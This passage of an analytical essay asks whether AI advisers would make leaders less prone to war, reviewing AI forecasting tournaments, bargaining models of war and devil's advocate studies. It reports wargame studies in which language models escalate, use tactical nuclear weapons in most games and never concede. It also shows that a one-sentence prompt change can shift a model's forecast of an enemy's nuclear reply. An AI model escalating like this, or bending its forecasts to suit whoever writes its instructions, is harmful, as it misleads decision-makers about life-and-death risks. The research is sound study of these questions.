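Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old human forecasts by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of the best bots against the professionals over two years. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

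| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals always win by a large margin, but they no longer do. The four best individual forecasters in the summer tournament were still human. However, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in another Metaculus contest on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

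Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. A president who averaged the forecasts of every AI in his government might therefore do worse than one who relied on a few with good records.

An AI that matches superforecasters is more than the counter-case needs. Superforecasters are the best of the tournament volunteers who outperformed Friedman's officials. The comparison between volunteers and officials is rough, but an AI as good as superforecasters very probably forecasts ordinary world events better than most leaders do.

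### Rare events and "what if" questions

The Hainan forecast is unusual partly because the decision depends so heavily on a small probability. For the cautious president, the 2% chance of a strike on Hawaii accounts for 100 of his average loss of 163.6. If the true chance were 0.2%, his average loss would fall to 73.6, which is less than the base is worth to him, so he would attack.

Forecasting tournaments can hardly detect a tenfold error in the probability of a rare event. When the true chance is 2%, a forecaster who says 0.2% worsens their Brier score by an average of (0.02 − 0.002)², or about 0.0003, which is tiny compared with GPT-4.5's score of 0.101. Two systems could therefore have nearly identical records even if one's estimate would lead a president to hold back and the other's would lead him to go ahead. It would take hundreds of similar crises to show which was right.

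The president is also asking what will happen *if* he attacks, which Alexander (2026) calls a conditional forecast in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully grasp the idea. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected steady improvement but thought AI was still worse at this than the top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. Tournament results alone therefore can't justify confidence in the 12%. But nobody has measured how well presidents answer such questions, and the AI might be better at it than they are.

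A president needs to know what a strike would cause, and even a correct conditional forecast can be misleading about that. American presidents would probably order strikes like the one on Hainan mainly in wars that were already going badly and might turn nuclear anyway. An AI might therefore correctly forecast that nuclear war is likely in cases where the United States strikes, even though the strike itself adds little to the danger.

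Alexander describes a possible solution, making conditional forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in whether the strike happens. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has shown how well it works. Since nobody can rerun history to check, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

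### Playing a leader and advising one

Researchers have also put language models into simulated crises, and the results have alarmed many people. Most of these experiments test how an AI behaves when it plays a leader. An AI that behaves recklessly in that role might still be a good judge of what real leaders will do.

If an AI adviser makes its forecasts by playing the enemy, its own habits as a player become its prediction of what the enemy will do. For example, if an AI plays China in a hundred games and uses a nuclear weapon in twelve, someone may tell the president that there is a 12% chance of a nuclear response from Beijing.

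Language models differ a lot in how readily they escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises two earlier studies. In one, five models played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and all five tended to escalate. In the other, which covered 400 scenarios, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models in that study were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

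Elbaum and Panter then repeated a version of the 14-day game to see whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They chose Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each country's actions for escalation, with −2 for a peace negotiation and 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to balance its objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
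| Make its answers less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Each prompt added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800 words of instructions, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons when given the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They may be right about an AI that plays or recommends moves, but they tested only one small model and didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

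The same result is worrying for an AI that forecasts the enemy's moves, because a sentence about de-escalation can change the forecast without making the Chinese leadership any calmer. If a well-meaning official added one to the instructions of the model that plays China, the forecast chance of a nuclear reply might fall from 12% to 5%, and the president would be more likely to attack. An official who wanted the strike could lower the forecast this way on purpose. A delegate that plays the enemy should have instructions that make it accurate rather than peaceful, and the president should know what they are.

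*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American graduate students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. This doesn't show who was right, because the students weren't experts and the simulations had no correct answers. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and rarely reasoned about opponents as adversaries. An adviser that reasons this way could miss the hostile responses that the president most needs to hear about.

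### What happened when models predicted each other

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested both how AI models play as rival nuclear powers and how well they predict each other's moves. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. These models are no longer the strongest, but the experiment is unusually informative because each turn a model had to assess the situation, then predict its rival's next move, before choosing a public signal and a private action. Both sides moved at the same time, and the game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

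As players, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games: Claude in 86%, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of them chose any of the eight concession options, even when they were losing. In Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Peters cites that figure as the share of simulated conflicts in which AI used nuclear weapons, but signalling includes alerts and threats.

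The models' predictions of their rivals' moves are better evidence about an AI adviser. Payne placed every action on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too much aggression. Payne considers the predictions generally accurate.

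GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of the open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its rivals didn't anticipate the change. In turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to make an all-out conventional effort on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

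Only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed. The rivals were also language models, and a model that predicts another model badly might predict people better or worse. Still, Payne's models were worst at predicting a rival that was losing and running out of time. A president would most need accurate predictions then, because the RUSI simulations suggest that a country is most likely to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a conventional war.

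Payne also found that the models often predicted restraint even though their written reasoning described the danger. In that 12-turn game, Claude's reasoning included the possibility that desperation would overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. A president who read only the prediction would have missed this, so it would help to read the reasoning too.

### Assessing a real war as it happened

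Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, came closer to testing an AI as an adviser. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, around the start of the war in which the United States and Israel attacked Iran. For each moment, they gave language models only the news public at the time and asked what would happen next. They used 42 questions with checkable answers and five open-ended ones. The models' training had ended before the war began, so they couldn't have memorised the answers.

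The models often focused on incentives, deterrence and the forces already committed rather than political rhetoric, and some predicted escalation before the fighting started. They were most reliable on economics and logistics, and less consistent on political signals, unstable leadership and situations with many actors. That is discouraging for the Hainan forecast, which depends mainly on how a few Chinese leaders would interpret a signal. Schub attributes a similar gap in political knowledge to leaders who sideline their diplomats.

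The experiment didn't test whether AI would have thought of the right questions. Li and colleagues chose the moments in hindsight, partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. The moments included missiles fired towards British bases on Cyprus and Qatar's decision to halt energy production. A president deciding in February whether to attack would have needed someone to raise those possibilities before anyone knew they mattered.

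The models also predicted at first that the conflict would soon be contained. They shifted towards predicting a longer, more entrenched war only as the news got worse, and the fighting was still under way when Li and colleagues published their study on 18 March. Leaders who start wars often expect them to be short, and these models would have done little at the outset to correct that expectation.

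## Does accurate information favour peace?

The third premise of the counter-case is that correcting a leader's errors makes attack look worse. In the earlier example of a president deciding alone whether to seize a province, this depended only on whether his errors had made attack look better or worse than it was. But his enemy can also make offers, refuse them and hold mistaken beliefs of its own, so whether accurate information prevents a war depends partly on who receives it.

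### Why disagreement about the odds can cause war

Even the winner of a war would have been better off getting the same result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides who know this don't agree on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. If A's chance of winning is *p*, war is worth 100*p* − 10 to A, so A won't accept less than that. War is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10 to B, so B will let A have up to 100*p* + 10. Both countries prefer any split between those two figures to a war. This bargaining range is always 20 wide, because a settlement saves the 20 that the two sides would spend on fighting. A weak country gets a worse deal than a strong one, but some deal is always better than war for both.

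That holds only if both sides agree on *p*. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought wars usually begin because the two sides disagree. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2010) quotes his view that crises end in war when "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Political scientists call this mutual optimism, meaning that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning total more than 100%.

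Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war and B thinks it has a 60% chance. A demands at least 60 and B demands at least 50, but there is only 100 to share, so no deal satisfies both. Now A's faithful delegate convinces it that its chance is only 50%. A will then accept as little as 40, so any deal that gives it between 40 and 50 avoids the war.

The delegate didn't need to change B's mind, even though B is still too optimistic. The two estimates now add up to 110%, and the countries can reach a deal as long as the total is no more than 120%, because war would cost each of them 10. If war cost each of them 20, the limit would be 140%. An adviser can therefore prevent a very destructive war by correcting only part of a leader's error.

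### When only one side learns the truth

Suppose both countries believe that A has a 30% chance of winning. A holds a share of the prize worth 30 and B holds a share worth 70. They expect war to be worth only 20 to A and 60 to B, so neither attacks. Then A's AI finds a gap in B's air defences and calculates that A's true chance of winning is 55%.

| Who knows the true figure | A needs at least | B will let A have at most | Result |
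|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 40 | Peace, with A keeping 30 |
| Only A | 45 | 40 | War |
| Both | 45 | 65 | A deal that gives A between 45 and 65 |

The AI's estimate is perfectly accurate, yet it leads to a war that would not have happened without it. If B had also seen and believed the estimate, it would have given up some of its share, and the two countries would have avoided war. So whether an accurate assessment leads to war can depend on whether both sides have it and believe it.

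Bad news can favour peace even if A keeps it secret. When A learned that its chance was 50% and not 70%, it asked for less. Good news leads A to ask for more, and B then has to believe that the demand is justified. If leaders are mostly too optimistic, as the counter-case assumes, an accurate delegate will mostly bring them bad news and secrecy won't matter much. But a capable delegate will also look for weak points in the enemy's defences, and will find some that the enemy doesn't know about.

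A could try telling B about the 55%. Fearon explains that this often fails because a country that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so B would expect a weak A to make the same claim. If B gives A the 45 it demands, B keeps 55. If B refuses, it keeps its 70 if A is bluffing, but if A is telling the truth, they fight a war that is worth 35 to B. B does better by refusing unless it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that A is telling the truth. B may therefore reason well and still end up in a war that leaves it worse off than conceding would have.

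A could prove its claim by showing B the gap in B's air defences, but B would then close it and A would lose its advantage. It might help more if B had its own AI. If that AI found the same gap, B could fix it. If it reached the same 55% estimate from evidence that B couldn't change, such as the size of A's economy, B might concede. But an equally good AI won't necessarily reach the same estimate, because each country knows secrets about its own forces that the other's AI doesn't have.

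### Can two sensible rivals both be optimistic?

Some political scientists doubt that mutual optimism explains wars between rational countries. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue this using a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own roll. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or pays.

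Nobody ever plays, however good their roll. A 4 beats more numbers than it loses to, so Alice and Bob might each decide to play with a 4 or higher. But a 4 can then tie at best, so both should refuse with it. Once they see this, they will play only with a 5 or a 6. A 5 is then a bad roll for the same reason, and if both play only with a 6, they can only tie and lose their fees.

If war likewise requires both sides to choose it, an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that the enemy is strong. A president who is confident of victory should ask why the other side, which knows its own army better than he does, is also willing to fight. A delegate could raise this question without any new intelligence, and it might remove much of the president's optimism. This correction won't always be right, because the enemy may be bluffing or overconfident.

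Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay's result depends on two implausible assumptions: that either side can impose peace even if the other would rather fight, and that the terms of peace don't depend on what happens in the crisis. If a satisfied country could always reply to a rejected offer by continuing the talks, they argue, the dissatisfied country could never go to war, so its rival would have no reason to offer it anything. In their own model, B thinks A is probably weak, so it makes a low offer, knowingly risking war for better terms. If A is strong, it rejects the offer. The 55% in the earlier example leads to fighting in the same way.

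In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, their reply to Slantchev and Tarar, Fey and Ramsay (2011) accept for the sake of argument that either side can start a war alone, but conclude that this makes *mutual* optimism beside the point. They compare it to an office shared by two students, where the light may often be on when both are there, but either could have switched it on alone. They also object that Slantchev and Tarar's model gives private information to only one country and defines the other as optimistic exactly when it makes the risky offer.

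A result in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) matters more than the dispute for a leader with an AI adviser. It applies to crises in which the terms of peace are fixed and either side can attack. If both sides are optimistic, giving one of them full information leads to war, even if there would otherwise have been peace.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. Two countries hold 50 each, and each is equally likely to have poison gas, only gas masks, or neither. A country with gas has a 90% chance of beating one with neither, but only a 30% chance against one with masks. In any other war, each side has an equal chance of winning. Suppose war costs each side 5.

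If neither country knows what the other has, countries with gas attack, while a country with only masks keeps the peace. Its decision matters only if the other country isn't already attacking, and a country that isn't attacking has no gas. Against those opponents, a country with only masks has a 50% chance of winning, which is too low to justify war. Its chance against a random opponent would be 57%, which would make war slightly better than peace.

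Now one country has an AI that shows it exactly what its rival has, and the rival knows this. If the country with the AI has gas and sees that its rival has masks, it no longer attacks. The rival therefore can't treat restraint as a sign that the other country has no gas. The rival's chance goes back up to 57%, and it attacks, even when both countries have only masks and would otherwise have stayed at peace.

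| Who knows what the other country has | Pairings that end in war |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 5 of 9 |
| One country, and its rival knows this | 7 of 9 |
| One country, in secret | 4 of 9 |
| Both countries | 4 of 9 |

The counts would change with other odds, but the example shows that an accurate adviser can provoke a war by making its own country more careful. It also shows that knowledge is sometimes safer when the rival doesn't know the country has it.

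In the first example, correcting A alone brought peace because A could then accept a smaller share, which left room for a deal that B liked better than war. In the gas example, however, the split is fixed at 50–50, so the informed country has nothing to offer its rival. If the terms could change, the four wars that remain when both countries are fully informed would also disappear. An accurate adviser is more likely to help a leader who is willing to use its advice in negotiations than one who only uses it to decide whether to attack.

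### The cost of finding out

A country often doesn't know its own strength until it investigates. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) mentions Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, which were partly meant to test how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. In the paper's model, country A can pay to learn its own strength in private. Country B then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether A has investigated, and A either accepts or goes to war.

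The model uses the usual prize of 100 and war costs of 10 for each side. A's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 35% to 65%.

| Price of investigating | How often A investigates | B offers A | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 45 | 33% |
| 3 | 90% of the time | 41.6 | 40% |
| Just under 3.75 | 86% of the time | Just over 40 | 43% |
| 4 | Never | 40 | 0% |

When investigating is too expensive, neither side knows how strong A is. War is worth 40 to A on average, so B offers 40 and A accepts instead of fighting. When investigating is cheap, A always does it. B expects this and offers 45 to make a refusal less likely, but A still fights if it finds that its chance of winning is better than 55%.

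War is most likely when the price of investigating is moderate. B would offer only 40 if it were sure that A hadn't investigated, and A would then find it worth paying to learn whether it should refuse. If B were sure that A had investigated, it would offer 45, and A would no longer find it worth paying. So A investigates only some of the time, and B offers something in between. As the price rises, B's offer falls towards 40. A investigates slightly less often, but when it does investigate, it is more likely to reject the offer. The second effect is larger, so war becomes more likely.

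AI will probably make it cheaper for countries to assess their own forces. In this example, cutting the cost from 4 to 3 raises the chance of war from zero to 40%, and cutting it further to 1 lowers that chance only to 33%. So an AI that was only somewhat cheaper than a large military exercise could be worse for peace than either no AI or an almost free one. The danger is probably smaller in practice than in the model, where B makes only one offer and A can't show B what it has found. In a real crisis, the two sides could keep talking.

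Private learning can also prevent wars in the model. If A's chance of winning could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, B sometimes offers only 30. If A hasn't investigated, it refuses, because war is worth 40 to it on average. If it had learned that its chance was only 35%, it would have accepted, because war would then be worth only 25. This is the kind of restraint hoped for in the counter-case, and it again comes from a country learning that its chances are worse than it thought.

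Gibilisco and colleagues also cite research by Tchaouchev on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Uncertainty about how well cannons worked at first increased conflict. Later battles showed everyone how effective cannons were, and conflict declined as states' beliefs converged. Battles are a destructive way to share information, but their results are visible to everyone and hard to fake.

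### What satellites did

Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke studied disputes between countries from 1950 to 2010 and described the results for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in 2021. They found that countries with their own reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to suffer attacks as part of major military disputes, even after they allowed for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Good commercial satellite images were available for only about the last ten of those years, so the study mostly concerns governments that had their own satellites.

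The result supports the view that information can reduce war, but it doesn't settle the matter. Few governments had such satellites for most of that period, and those that did were unusual in other ways. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, also had huge nuclear arsenals. Statistical controls may not have separated the satellites' effect from everything else that discouraged attacks on these countries. The finding does at least fit the historical record. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that marked the early Cold War.

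Early and Gartzke's explanation also implies a limit on what an AI adviser could do. A country can see that satellites are watching it and can do little to stop them, so it knows a surprise attack is unlikely to work. An advantage that everyone can see and nobody can easily remove tends to produce concessions. But a spy who finds a secret flaw in the enemy's defences can't reveal it without losing the advantage, so his government is tempted to use it in an attack. The AI that found the gap in B's air defences is much more like the spy than the satellite.

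Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a hard test for the theory. Shortly before it, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that Russia couldn't hide its build-up, and suggested that the size of the force it would need without surprise "could give Putin pause". Putin invaded anyway. In a later article for 360info, they conceded that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. They added that satellite images had helped Ukraine find and stop Russian columns, so the information made the invasion less successful even though it didn't prevent it.

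One failure doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows how much two sides can disagree about even when they see the same images. Everyone could count Russia's tanks, yet many observers still thought Putin was bluffing, and most analysts who took the threat seriously expected Ukraine to collapse.

Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, explains how a strong country and a weak one can both see a path to victory, even if they agree about who is stronger. Russia, for example, had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities by one widely used measure. In Debs's model, the strong country hopes its enemy won't survive the first battle, while the weak country hopes to survive it and then outlast an opponent who tires of fighting. An AI that estimated only the balance of forces wouldn't change either hope. To do that, it would also have to estimate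 whether the weaker army would hold together and how long the stronger government would keep fighting.

Governments will also try to stop rival AIs from making these judgments. Satellites made tanks and missile silos easier to see, but countries found other things to hide, such as their ability to hack each other's computer networks. If AI can infer an army's readiness from its fuel purchases or its soldiers' phones, the army has reason to disguise the purchases, take away the phones or plant false data. Readiness and resolve are hard to predict and fairly easy to fake, so better prediction may not leave rivals with fewer secrets. Gibilisco and colleagues mention an earlier model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which countries that arm in secret deliberately keep their rivals guessing about their strength, giving up some chance of a peaceful deal to bargain from a stronger position.

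### When the truth favours attack

Sharing an accurate assessment removes one cause of war, but Fearon's other main cause, the commitment problem, can remain even when both sides agree about everything. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning today, but B is rearming and A's chance will fall to 30% within five years. A war now is worth 50 to A. Once B has rearmed, it will never let A have more than 40 and may offer as little as 20. An accurate forecast of B's rearmament therefore gives A a reason to attack now, while a president who hadn't noticed it might have stayed at peace.

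B could promise A 55 of the prize permanently, which would be better for both of them than fighting today. But A has no reason to believe that B will keep its promise once it is strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Telling both sides the truth about B's growth doesn't solve it, because B still can't bind its future self. More information could help if it let A check that B was keeping to an agreed limit on its forces. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same argument to AI. If one country is about to develop an AI far more capable than humans, its rivals may attack before it succeeds, because they can't trust any promise about how that country will behave afterwards.

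Accurate information can also lead to an attack by showing that it is likely to succeed. Suppose a president values the destruction of an enemy weapons plant at 20 and puts the losses from a raid at 2. He guesses that the raid has a 50% chance of success, which makes it worth 8. Negotiations would get him partial limits on the plant, worth 12, so he negotiates. If his AI correctly estimates the chance at 90%, the raid is worth 16 and he orders it. He can't easily use this knowledge to negotiate a better deal, because if he explained why the raid would work, the enemy would move the plant or defend it better. In Debs's model, a strong country is similarly tempted to crush its opponent now to avoid making concessions later. An AI that correctly predicted the opponent's collapse would increase that temptation.

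A leader's motives may also have little to do with the odds of winning. Fearon treats each country as a single decision-maker, but he considers it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. The president in the one-leader example held 45 and stayed at peace once he learned that his chance of winning was 50%. Suppose that only 2 of the war's cost of 10 falls on him, and that a war would rally the public and save his job, a benefit worth 15 to him. War is then worth 50 − 2 + 15 = 63 to him, which is more than the 45 he holds, so he attacks.

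The leader's enemy won't offer him enough to prevent war either. If it also thinks he has a 50% chance of winning and would lose 10 by fighting, it will let him have at most 60. That leaves no deal that he and the enemy would both accept, although they know the true odds and the war is bad for both countries. Giving voters the same assessment might help if they punished him for starting a war that the country was better off avoiding.

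A leader can also use accurate advice to learn how far he can push without starting a war. Imagine that A would get 45 from fighting and thinks the most B would concede is somewhere between 55 and 75, with every value equally likely. A could safely demand 55, but it does best on average by demanding 60 and accepting a 25% risk of war. If an AI narrows the range to between 63 and 67, A's best demand is 63, which carries no risk if the AI is right.

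The AI has made war less likely here, but it has also helped A take more from B and left A with less room for error. If B's real limit is 61, B would have accepted a demand for 60 but will fight over 63. A forecast like the one for the Hainan strike could have this effect if it gave a president an exact estimate of how much damage Beijing would tolerate before using nuclear weapons. He might plan a campaign that stopped just short of that point. Beijing's tolerance could then shrink as the damage mounted, and he would cross a limit that had been higher when the AI measured it.

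## Does arguing the other side change decisions?

The fourth premise of the counter-case is that the leader hears the correction and believes it. A delegate might get through to a president by arguing against the plan he favours. Governments and companies have long had people do this, often by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the preferred option whatever they believe. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having an official argue against each candidate for sainthood.

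In theory, a devil's advocate helps because advisers often agree too early, and an objection keeps the discussion open. An official who knows an awkward fact may mention it once somebody else has voiced a doubt. The majority also has to give its reasons, which may turn out to be weak. An authentic dissenter, who argues against the option because they think it is wrong, can do all of this too. But a president can appoint a devil's advocate whenever he likes, whereas he can't count on having an authentic dissenter in the room, and people who disagree may keep quiet in front of him.

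### Assigned critics and real ones

Much of the early research compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies of such techniques over fifty years. The experiments favoured the devil's advocate, while case studies inside organisations gave more support to dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a counter-plan. Most people in the experiments were students, and Fjermestad notes that the experiments left out leadership, so they provide little evidence about groups whose most powerful member already knows what he wants.

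Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether an assigned critic works as well as one who really disagrees. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four at a partitioned table to discuss by computer how much compensation an injured person should get, but the messages they read from the rest of the group were prewritten. The options ran from almost nothing to over $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum. The arguments were always the same, but participants learned either that this was the member's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

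Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in defence of their original position. Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate group seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right.

If that is correct, a devil's advocate could make a war more likely. The president might treat the objections as a performance, practise answering them, and become surer of his plan. However, Nemeth's count of thoughts doesn't measure confidence or changed decisions. The difference she reports is between devil's advocates and authentic dissenters, so it doesn't show that an advocate makes people more one-sided than having no critic would.

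Nemeth's second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew that she meant what she said. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who followed a script. In one version, she was a member who disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that she privately agreed with them, knew that she believed her own argument, or didn't know what she thought.

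Participants came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only when nobody had asked the dissenter to dissent. What the group knew about an assigned advocate's beliefs made no difference, and an advocate who sincerely believed the arguments did no better than one who was pretending. Nemeth suggests that people treat anyone playing a role differently, partly because there is no point trying to change that person's mind. However, a president choosing between attacking and waiting needs good judgment about those options more than a longer list of ideas.

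German researchers studied the habit of looking mainly for information that supports the favoured option, which is closer to the problem a war council faces. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, in which real disagreement did more to prevent one-sided searching than a devil's advocate did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that a devil's advocate also reduced the bias, but by less. They found the bias to be stronger in groups with a directive leader and when an elected representative made the decision, conditions that describe a president and his cabinet fairly well.

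An assigned critic may also help people who already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups divide money between two alternatives over several decisions, to see whether they would keep funding a losing choice. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did so less. Perhaps having an advocate made it easier for the minority to speak. A president whose advisers privately disagree might therefore gain more from appointing an advocate than one whose advisers all agree, though people usually appoint an advocate because everyone agrees.

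### George Ball and the Israeli review unit

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, opposed sending American troops to fight in Vietnam. In a memo of 1 July 1965, he told President Lyndon Johnson that nobody could assure him of beating the Viet Cong, however many soldiers he sent. Ball believed his warning and had access to the president, but later that month Johnson announced that he would raise the American force from 75,000 to 125,000.

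James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy at the State Department and the White House, argued in The Atlantic in 1968 that the administration had tamed Ball by making him its official doubter. Colleagues regularly invited him to make his case. In Thomson's account, this kept the meetings pleasant and left the policy unchanged, because Ball could feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues could feel that they had heard both sides.

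Ball disliked being called a devil's advocate. In his memoirs he wrote that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard of Ball's opposition wouldn't think the administration was divided. If so, Johnson put Ball in roughly the same position as Nemeth's experimenter put the sincere advocate, where everyone could know that he believed his argument and still treat making it as his job.

It is hard to say how much the label mattered. Johnson did engage with Ball's argument, asking at a meeting on 21 July whether a withdrawal would make other countries see the United States as a paper tiger. He may have accepted that the odds were poor and still thought that leaving would be worse than staying. If so, Ball persuaded him about the odds, and the counter-case failed at its fifth premise, that the leader acts on the correction. It is also impossible to know whether Johnson would have hesitated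 longer without a licensed critic.

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a small, permanent review unit to challenge its own assessments. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described it in 2007 as an office of experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and who could send memos straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. In principle, this avoids many of the usual weaknesses of a devil's advocate, since the critics had expertise, time and a way to bypass their superiors.

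Israeli military intelligence had a unit whose task was to argue the opposite of whatever the directorate thought, but it did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023. According to Israeli press reports after the attack, the head of the unit had written more than once in the preceding weeks that Hamas might be ready for a confrontation. These papers did not change the prevailing view that Israel had deterred Hamas. They were much vaguer than a warning of an invasion, so even readers who believed them might not have prepared for what happened. Readers also had an easy reason to discount them, because the unit was required to disagree and its disagreement alone was no evidence that this time was different.

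### What AI critics have done in groups

An AI has no career or friendships to risk by playing devil's advocate. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at using one this way in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They put 350 people into 120 groups, mostly of three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from a separate AI system before its discussion.

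Some groups had no critic, and the others had one of four kinds. The critic challenged either the group's majority or the AI's prediction, and it either asked a few questions at the start or joined in throughout. Only the critic that challenged the AI's prediction throughout made groups significantly more accurate, and the gain was small (0.135 standard deviations). This is weak evidence, because even if none of the four critics had any effect, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in six. Challenging the majority, which is what a devil's advocate normally does, had no significant effect.

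The groups with the most successful critic talked longer, rated their own performance lower than groups in any other condition did, and thought less of their teammates' contributions. A president who judges advisers by how well the meeting seemed to go might dismiss one who was helping. Other participants stopped listening when a critic repeated itself.

A later experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), found a larger gain. It gave 138 groups of three strangers a "hidden profile" task, a standard test of whether people share what they know. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship, rated on ten attributes. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each member alone saw two more. The best candidate had four exceptional ratings and the others had three each, but three of the best candidate's four were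 on attributes that only one member saw. Before any discussion, each person's information pointed to a different candidate.

In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It wrote to the whole group in one of these conditions and to each member privately in the other. It played devil's advocate when the group was agreeing quickly and nobody had objected, by naming a rival candidate and giving reasons to prefer them. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer.

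| Condition | Groups that all chose the best candidate | Members who received a devil's advocate message |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (33%) | None |
| AI writes to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) | 56% |
| AI writes to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 76% |

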